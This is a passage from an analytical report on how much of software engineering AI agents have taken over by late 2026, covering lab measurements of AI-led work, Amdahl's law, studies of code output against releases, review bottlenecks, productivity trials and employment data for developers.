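The 25% counts only the tasks that agents finished without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but that 75% includes tasks an agent finished after a single correction from a researcher. If agents finished 25 of 100 such tasks alone and 45 with help, and failed at 30, OpenAI would still report 25%, though 70 of the tasks got done. Help seems to have been common. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half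 of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

### How much of the work AI leads at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure how far AI has taken over all of its AI research and development, including work that people don't hand to agents. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish such figures. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026, including messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of different sizes. Claude then investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over.

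The ratings range from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. In August 2026, AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work. It "led" about 26%, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The Rundown AI notes that the index gives more weight to work that takes people longer, so short tasks can't inflate it much. The main weakness is that Claude rated its own role from written records. A decision two people reached over lunch may leave no record, and AI probably has the least to do with decisions of that kind.

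### Will people keep deciding what to build?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding what to build even as models improve. The closest data concern much smaller decisions. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

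The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's choice was weak, so it also ran the test on 127 moments when the choice was strong. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of those cases.

The two results can be combined to ask when a model would be the better guide overall. If *w* is the share of a researcher's choices that are weak, the model wins this often:

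*64% × w + 20% × (1 − w)*

If one in five of the researcher's choices is weak, the model wins about 29% of the time. It wins more than half the time only if over two thirds are weak, which seems unlikely for experienced people. These estimates are rough because the 20% describes several models, not just the best one, and some of the other 80% may have been ties. The judge also knew that the researcher's strong moves had worked out, but could only guess where the model's suggestions would have led.

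People who expect judgement to stay human can cite the 20%, and those who disagree can cite the rise from 51% to 64% in five months. Neither figure covers product decisions, which can take much longer to evaluate. A researcher learns within hours whether checking a particular log file was a good idea, but the invoice company may need a year to learn whether customers wanted the export button.

Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Slow feedback is a reason to doubt this, because training works best with many attempts that a computer can score, and a company decides what to build next quarter only four times a year. But cheap coding lets a company build three versions of a feature and see which one customers use. That turns part of the decision into an experiment, and agents are already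 good at experiments with a clear measure of success. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and customers' clicks are a poor guide to whether they will renew their contracts.

According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

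It is therefore fair to say that people decide what to build in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that they always will. They may continue to do so even if agents become better at it. The owner of the invoice company, for example, may still want to choose its products because it is her money and she will have to answer to the customers.

### The stages compared

The degrees of automation in this table are rough judgements for December 2026. They describe companies that use agents heavily, and most companies will have automated less.

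| Stage | What AI has taken over | What people mostly still do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and choice of what to build | Little beyond drafts, checks and suggestions | Set goals and choose between them | Weak |
| Design | Much of the method for single problems | Decide how large systems fit together | Weak for architecture, moderate for single problems |
| Test writing | Much of the writing and running | Decide what the right answer is | Moderate, but the best figures are old |
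| Code review | A first search for bugs | Approve changes and judge whether they fit | Moderate for catching extra bugs, weak for replacing people |
| Release | Little beyond what ordinary scripts already did | Decide whether to go ahead | Weak |
| Operation and incident repair | Much of the monitoring and diagnosis | Approve risky fixes and handle what agents miss | Moderate for monitoring, weak for incidents |
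| Long-term maintenance | Many separate repairs and upgrades | Choose priorities and keep the program coherent | Moderate for separate repairs, very weak over several years |

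## If code is written so much faster, why is software not released as much faster?

Before software reaches users, people have to decide what it should do, review the code and release it, and AI has sped up that work much less than it has sped up coding. *Amdahl's law* shows how much the slower parts matter. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines that divide a calculation among several processors, but it holds for any job in which only one part gets faster:

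*total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part became. Estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding differ widely, so the table uses three. The 11% is the share spent on new code in Microsoft's 2024 survey, and the 29% is the share spent writing code at SAP. The 50% is close to SAP's figure when debugging and running tests also count as coding.

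| Coding's share of the week | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 times | 1.11 times | 1.12 times |
| 29% | 1.17 times | 1.35 times | 1.41 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |

These figures hold only if the other work on each feature takes as long as before. Developers gain more if AI also shortens design or meetings, and less if the extra code slows other work down. Suppose coding takes 29% of the time and becomes instant, but the other work on each feature takes 20% longer because colleagues have longer pull requests to read. The total speed-up is then 1.17 instead of 1.41.

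### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how far the gains from faster coding carry through to released software. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot to study more than 100,000 developers before and after they started using an AI tool.

They matched each of these developers with a similarly active one who had not adopted the tool, using the second developer's record from exactly a year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable, because many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the matched developer had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date.

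The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For unattended agents, the economists counted only the agents' own contributions.

| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Unattended agent | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
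| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects (repositories) worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

No developer was followed through all three kinds of tool, so the last column adds up separate effects. The autocomplete users had subscribed to Copilot in 2022, while the others adopted agents in 2025. The 1.3 for releases leaves out unattended agents, which could not publish a release themselves. It may be too low, since code from those agents could still have helped a developer publish one sooner.

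Some of the 17.3-fold increase in code is probably padding, because agents tend to write longer code than people do. But longer code doesn't explain why commits rose 2.8 times and releases only 1.3 times. A burst of activity around adoption doesn't explain the gains well either. When the economists ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular packaging tool without AI, its adopters were making only 23% more commits after the first few months.

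The figures average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as full-time ones. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, agents working beside developers raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter and by 62% for the most active quarter. GitHub's total output therefore rose by less than the table suggests.

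The release figures also cover a smaller group. A percentage change needs a starting value above zero, so the figures exclude everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, leaving about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code users. Demirer and colleagues found a similar drop from the gain in lines of code to the gain in releases at every level of activity, so the difference in samples is probably not the main cause of the gap.

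The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. A company that runs its program on its own servers, like the invoice company, may update it ten times a day without publishing a release on GitHub. A project that publishes one release a month both before and after adopting agents shows no gain, even if each release now contains three times as many features.

### Why more code adds so little

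Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review and coordination. How much extra code helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, plenty of one input can largely replace the other.

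They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to that of the bicycle example. If an agent writes five versions of the export button in the time one used to take, but a colleague can still review only one a day, the other four do little for customers.

With equal weights on code and human work, the formula for one stage is:

*Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)*

*X* is the amount of code and *Y* is the output of the next stage, both relative to their old levels. Human work stays the same. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the code multiplies output by 1.21, and unlimited code multiplies it by only 1.26.

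The equal weights are only an illustration. In the values that fit the data best, code has a weight of 0.75. Doubling the amount of code then multiplies the output of the next stage by 1.43, and unlimited code would multiply it by 1.59. But there are five stages between a line of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each. Applying the formula five times with these weights shows that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

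Agents working alongside the developer raised releases by 20%. If the model is roughly right, they must have helped with later stages as well as with writing code. The number of files changed also suggests this, since the extra code alone should have led developers to change 58% more files, but they changed 187% more.

The elasticity is much less certain than the decline it describes. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the autocomplete results alone, choosing two numbers to match five, and they call the model highly stylised. The limit for one stage is also very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 would put that limit at 2 times instead of 1.26, and 0.75 would put it at 8.

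The model also holds human work at each later stage fixed, although a developer who no longer types code can spend that time reviewing it. Amdahl's law, by contrast, assumes that she spreads the saved time over the rest of her work, so it limits the speedup to a factor of 2 for a job that is half coding.

### More apps, but not more use

Patel asked Amodei in February 2026 where all the new software was. Demirer and colleagues report increases in some software stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps on Google's store fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

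Total use of new apps did not rise. The combined downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat on the iPhone and Android stores and fell on Chrome's. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps did not even give people a better choice of small, specialised programs. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that find an audience still rises by a third.

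The study does not establish whether the extra apps were worse or whether people had no time to discover them. Its data also don't cover companies' internal software or most business software. Nobody in the study adopted an agent after December 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study of one company's private records found more favourable results, at least up to the point where code is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months.

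They reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine upkeep, which suggests that people did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

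It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once, so it could be due to better models, automated review or something unrelated.

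The gain was also uneven. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by an estimated 12% in older ones, a difference from zero that could have been due to chance. The quarter of users who relied most on AI roughly tripled their output while the lightest users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use more AI.

The firm placed no limit on spending, had many new projects and pushed AI hard, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for the industry. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

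### Review as a bottleneck

The added code strained reviewers. Across the company, pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

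The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. But there was so much more code that the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

Even so, engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because engineers may repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it, and some faults take months to appear. He and colleagues also didn't measure what reached customers, so the study can't show whether releases doubled too.

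Anthropic describes its own shortage of reviewers as an example of Amdahl's law, and other data suggest that the problem is common. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer and they completed only 21% more tasks. The gap between pull requests merged and tasks completed resembles the decline that Demirer and colleagues found, although teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

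Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces, but this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for who had contributed the code.

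The share fell below 30% for developers whom the analysis calls "fleet operators", whose work seems to be the most automated. In early 2024, before agents, their share was about 50%, and their work already received less review than other people's. Part of the gap therefore reflects who these developers are and how their projects work.

### DORA and the cost of failures

Faster merging doesn't help much if more of the changes fail. In 2025, Google's DORA survey linked heavier use of AI to faster but less stable delivery. The 2024 survey had linked it to slower delivery that was also less stable, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025).

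DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised that speed improved before stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) argues that AI magnifies an organisation's existing traits, and that gains in one part are often "lost to downstream chaos". Its survey ran in June and July 2025, before the more reliable agents were released that November.

Figures from a newer DORA report on the financial return from AI are harder to trust, at least secondhand. According to a blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), AI adoption is associated with 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents a month. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would handle less than half as many pull requests as before (1.6 ÷ 3.42 = 0.47). But according to the post, their output rose, so the two figures probably come from different data.

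### METR's trials

None of these studies randomly assigned AI use. METR did in an early 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

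The trial remains the best evidence that people can misjudge what AI does for them. Its measurement of AI's effect is outdated, because the tools date from before Claude 4, and imprecise, because the true slowdown could have been anything from 2% to 39%. The participants also knew their code very well, so AI had the least to offer them. The small gain in the older projects that He and colleagues studied fits that explanation.

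METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now needed 18% less time with AI, enough to finish about 1.2 times as many tasks. The other 47 needed 4% less time. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect or a slight slowdown.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to put up with the rules.

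*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% on average and 25% for the developer who gained most. But a reanalysis can't include the tasks that nobody submitted. Randomised trials of this kind get harder to run as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out.

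### Three figures from Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave three very different figures for AI's effect on the company's work. In February, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall. In March, 130 research staff answered a poll, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

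Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Agents write longer code, and engineers now merge improvements that nobody would have had time to make before. The poll question was limited to projects people would have worked on anyway, to exclude this extra work. Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought the question through, and expects the true gain to be somewhat less than fourfold.

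Even a correct estimate of output can overstate how much more valuable someone's work has become. Suppose an engineer at the invoice company used to finish 10 tasks a month, each worth 1 point. With AI, she finishes those 10 plus 30 small extras worth 0.1 points each, such as a chart of how often customers press the export button. She now does four times as many tasks, but their total value has risen only from 10 points to 13.

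METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Those answers may be too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

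Researchers have tried to measure time savings from records of work instead of people's memories. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff. It used a model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and found speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures apply only to the tasks people gave to Claude Code, not to all their work.

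Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of their working days, the project's 41 main contributors each did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

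Amodei's 15–20% is so much lower than the other two figures mainly because it seems to cover the progress of the whole company, not just the output of its staff. Amdahl's law shows that it can be consistent with the poll. If AI made people four times as fast at work that accounted for 17–22% of the time needed to develop a model, the overall speed-up would be 15–20%:

*1 ÷ (0.83 + 0.17 ÷ 4) = 1.15*

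*1 ÷ (0.78 + 0.22 ÷ 4) = 1.20*

Nobody has measured that share, and the poll was about a newer model than most people had when Amodei spoke. He told Patel that he expected the speed-up to keep growing, so it is probably larger by December 2026, though it could still be far below eight times.

### A lag or a lasting limit?

The gap between code and releases may be temporary, since release is the last step and would naturally respond last. The rewrite of Bun took 11 days, and the stable release came 98 days later. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, agents affected commits almost at once, but their effect on releases built up gradually.

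Organisations also take time to adapt. He and colleagues compare their results with what happened when companies bought computers between the 1970s and 1990s, where productivity rose only after the companies reorganised work and trained people. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some of today's bottlenecks are tasks AI does badly, while others come from ways of working that predate AI. For the second kind, he recommends smaller teams and more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

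AI tools are also reaching later stages of the work. Each stage they speed up raises *p* in Amdahl's law, and the limit on the overall speedup rises faster as *p* approaches 100%. If AI made 29% of the work instant, developers could finish 1.41 times as much. At 60% they could finish 2.5 times as much, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. Amodei gave Kamath the same twentyfold figure for a person who does only 5% of a task. On this view, a small gain in releases today could still be followed by a very large one, with most of the increase coming as *p* nears 100%.

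The case for a lasting limit is strongest outside the company, because faster coding doesn't give customers more time to try new programs. The invoice company's customers would not want it to change the export button every day. If the number of apps doubles and people's free time stays the same, the average app will get less use, however good it is.

Review differs from the other limits because it depends partly on how much risk a company accepts. The firm that He and colleagues studied reduced review delays by merging nearly a third of its pull requests without human review. Other companies could do the same immediately, but makers of medical devices or banking software would have good reason to wait for better evidence on what automated reviewers miss.

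So the gap between written and merged code looks mostly temporary, and some companies have already narrowed it. The gap between merged code and software that people use will probably last longer, because closing it depends on customers as well as engineers. AI may still help companies choose better features and find the right users sooner, which would make software more useful without more releases.

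## Has demand for software engineers fallen?

Demand for software engineers in the United States has not fallen by anything close to 90%, the last of Amodei's five thresholds. By one count, more Americans than ever were working as software developers in early 2026. But growth in coding jobs has slowed sharply since 2022, and companies have hired fewer young people for work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

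People easily mistake Amodei's forecasts about code for forecasts about jobs, partly because he has made both. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he has warned of 20% unemployment and the loss of half of all white-collar jobs. (His warning was about entry-level jobs.)

### Programmers, developers and the line between them

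US statistics distinguish programmers from developers mainly by who designs the program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* defines programmers as workers who "write, modify, and test code and scripts". Software developers analyse what users need, design the program, plan how its parts will work together and see to its maintenance. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* states that writing code is "not their primary responsibility", though some developers do it themselves. It treats software engineers as a type of developer. By these definitions, programmers do coding in the broad sense, while developers do something closer to software engineering.

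The bureau counted 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024 and 1,717,800 developer jobs in 2025. It projects that from 2024 to 2034 programmer jobs will fall by 6% and developer jobs will grow by 16%, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. A journalist could use the same projections to report that coding jobs are disappearing or that they are booming. The projected growth for the two occupations combined is 14%, close to the rate for developers, because there are so few programmers.

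The bureau has since become less optimistic about developers. In August 2026 it projected growth of 10% between 2025 and 2035, still more than three times the 3% it expects for all occupations. It expects the development of AI itself to add to demand.

Because there are far fewer programmers than developers, a change of job title can look like a collapse in programming jobs. If employers gave 12,000 programmers the title of developer and changed nothing else, the number of programmers would fall by 10% and the number of developers would rise by 0.7%. The number of programmers also began falling long before language models existed. By 2007, the number working full-time was already 30% below its 2000 level, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a government data series.

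In practice, the line between programmers and developers is blurred. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, explain in *AI and Coder Employment* that respondents to government household surveys give their job title and usual duties, and analysts then choose an occupation for them. In a 2018 sample, some of the people classed as developers had described their duties as "write code", "programming" or even "computer programmer". Crane and Soto also trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of programming, and developers scored near the top of all occupations. Developers' work therefore seems to be much closer to programmers' work than the official definitions suggest.

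Counts also differ by source. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which draws on a household survey, gives 297,506 programmers for 2024, about two and a half times the bureau's figure. For developers, the economist James Bessen's *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026) also gives a higher number than the bureau, a record 2.5 million in February 2026.

| Who counted, and whom | Jobs | Change |
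|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, programmers | 121,200 in 2024 | −6% projected by 2034 |
| Data USA, programmers | 297,506 in 2024 | −30% since 2018 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, developers | 1,717,800 in 2025 | +10% projected by 2035 |
| Bessen, developers | 2.5 million in February 2026 | More than +400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 |
| Crane and Soto, all "coders" | About 5.8 million in November 2022 | About +1% a year since then |

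### Slower growth and fewer young recruits

Crane and Soto avoid the problem of labels by studying every occupation in which programming is an important skill, including web developers and database administrators. Employment of these "coders" grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders were growing more slowly. To separate out this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, grows to 1,100 workers. At the same proportion, it would have 110 coders. If it has only 104, something specific to coders has to explain the missing six. Across the economy, they found that something specific to coders had cut growth in coding jobs by about three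 percentage points a year, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs after three years.

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of those people will have found other work. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, the effect usually kept its direction but lost statistical significance in about half of their tests.

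Employment responds slowly to a fall in demand, because companies can stop hiring long before their staff leave. If one developer in ten left the occupation each year and employers replaced none of them, employment would still be at 73% of its original level after three years, and would take about 22 years to fall by 90%.

Job postings respond quickly to changes in demand. Postings for software developers on Indeed, a large job site, fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, reported that they had risen by almost 15% since Claude Code appeared in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Poleg reports in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that they remained much weaker than the market as a whole in mid-August. Demand for new developers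 has therefore not disappeared, and whether it has risen or fallen depends on the starting date.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Other roles made up the rest, so their postings rose too. Postings are only a rough guide to hiring, because one posting can represent several jobs or none.

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people in exposed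 jobs were therefore 19% below where they would have been if they had kept pace:

*1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19*

A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, not just software developers. The researchers' estimates barely change when they exclude computer occupations. Using the same payroll data, SIEPR reports that employment fell notably among young software developers but held steady or grew among older ones.

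The ADP firms may not be typical, either. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at those firms fell 13 percentage points further behind in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In a national household survey, the gap was about 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agree much better in professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, with gaps of 23 and 21 points.

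Other studies find little or no effect on jobs. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' AI use to employer records. AI had changed how people spent their time at work, but not their employment, hours or earnings. An American study found that firms grew their workforce by 10% in the two years after adopting AI. That is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to buy new tools. The Danish study is better designed to detect effects on individual workers, but it dates from 2025, so it can't show much about the agents that came into wide use that year.

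### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

Software companies faced several other changes in the year the slowdown began. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, which made it more expensive to pay developers now for products that would earn money later. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the pattern in the payroll data to interest rates. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after rates started rising but before ChatGPT appeared.

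Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The test isn't conclusive, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. A stronger argument against interest rates as the main cause is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

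Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then almost stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that total employment in the industries with the most coders was about where it would have been had its pre-pandemic trend continued. Overhiring could therefore explain why those industries stopped growing for a time, but it doesn't easily explain why coders became a smaller share of their workforce.

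A tax change in 2022 made developers more expensive. Until then, American companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their taxable income at once, but the new rule made them spread the deduction over five years. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers previously had no taxable profit, but under the new rule it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year and so owed tax on at least $800,000. Studies disagree about whether companies cut research spending in response. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less, so tax is probably not the main cause.

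Education weakens the case that AI is responsible more than any of these other factors does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank from 17.9 points to 9.1. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would be a cause unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

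The timing suggests several causes. AI tools could do little of a developer's job in 2022, so the first fall in hiring was probably due more to interest rates and overhiring than to AI. The shortfall in coding jobs that Crane and Soto measured widened markedly only in mid-2024, when AI is a more plausible cause. Companies may also have hired less because they expected AI to replace people, before it had made anyone more productive.

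### Why cheaper software can mean more engineers or fewer

Automating part of a job reduces the work needed for each product, but it also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. Suppose the invoice company sells 100 new features a year, and each takes its engineers 40 hours. AI cuts that to 20 hours, which halves the cost of a feature, and the company passes the whole saving on to its customers.

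| Features customers buy | Hours per feature | Total engineering hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI | 40 | 4,000 |
| 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 |

Total engineering work rises only if customers buy more than twice as many features. Economists call demand *elastic* when a price cut leads customers to spend more in total, as in the last row.

Demand has to grow more if the AI costs money. At $100 an hour, a feature that took 40 hours of engineering used to cost $4,000. If it now costs $2,000, of which $500 pays for AI, the remaining $1,500 covers only 15 hours of engineering. Customers would then have to buy about 267 features for every 100 they bought before to keep the engineers as busy.

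One technology can both reduce and increase employment, as cash machines did for bank tellers. They took over much of a teller's work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of American tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Crane and Soto calculate that it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce.

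Demand for software has so far grown faster than developers' productivity. According to Bessen, output per developer, measured as software sales adjusted for prices, rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. Total output grew by about 9.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the 22 years, so companies needed more developers. Bessen sees no reason why a further 50% gain in productivity should have a different result.

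Bessen's figures don't prove that lower prices caused the growth in demand. Over the same years billions of people bought smartphones and companies moved their business online, and both would have increased demand for software even if prices hadn't fallen. Bessen also points out that such growth can end. For over a century, cheaper cloth created more textile jobs, until people had so much cloth that lower prices no longer increased demand much.

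The 2026 employment figures can't yet show whether demand for software will stay elastic. Steady employment could mean that customers are buying many more features, or that AI has not yet made a finished feature much cheaper. The small rise in releases after developers adopted agents makes the second explanation at least plausible. To tell which is right, researchers would need to compare the cost of a finished feature, the number of features customers buy and the hours engineers spend on each, before and after the same companies adopted agents. Most of the job data also end by mid-2026, before the newest models came out.

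Bessen thinks mass unemployment among developers is unlikely in the near future because people still have to design new products and check that the software works. His argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of that work. If AI did 95% of the engineering for each feature, customers would have to buy twenty times as many features to keep every engineer employed. If they bought only twice as many, demand for engineers would fall by 90%.

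## Is AI about to do software engineers' work end to end, and how could that be graded?

Six weeks before the end of Amodei's Davos window, AI could probably do more than half of the separate tasks that software engineers at the leading AI companies do. It was not doing most of engineers' work across the industry, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had handed all of its engineers' work to AI. Several other readings of the forecast can't be graded yet, either because they could still come true by 20 January 2027 or because nobody has published the figures needed to grade them.

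### What "most" could mean

Suppose an engineer at the invoice company has 100 tasks. Ninety are short tasks, such as correcting the time zone in the exported file, and take half an hour each. Ten are long tasks, such as redesigning how the program stores files, and take ten hours each. The short tasks take 45 hours in total and the long ones 100, so a model that does every short task and no long one does 90% of her tasks but only 31% of her work measured in hours (45 ÷ 145).

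Real models fail at some short tasks and manage some long ones. If a model completes 90% of the half-hour tasks and 35% of the ten-hour tasks, it does about 85% of the tasks and 52% of the hours:

*(0.90 × 45 + 0.35 × 100) ÷ 145 = 0.52*

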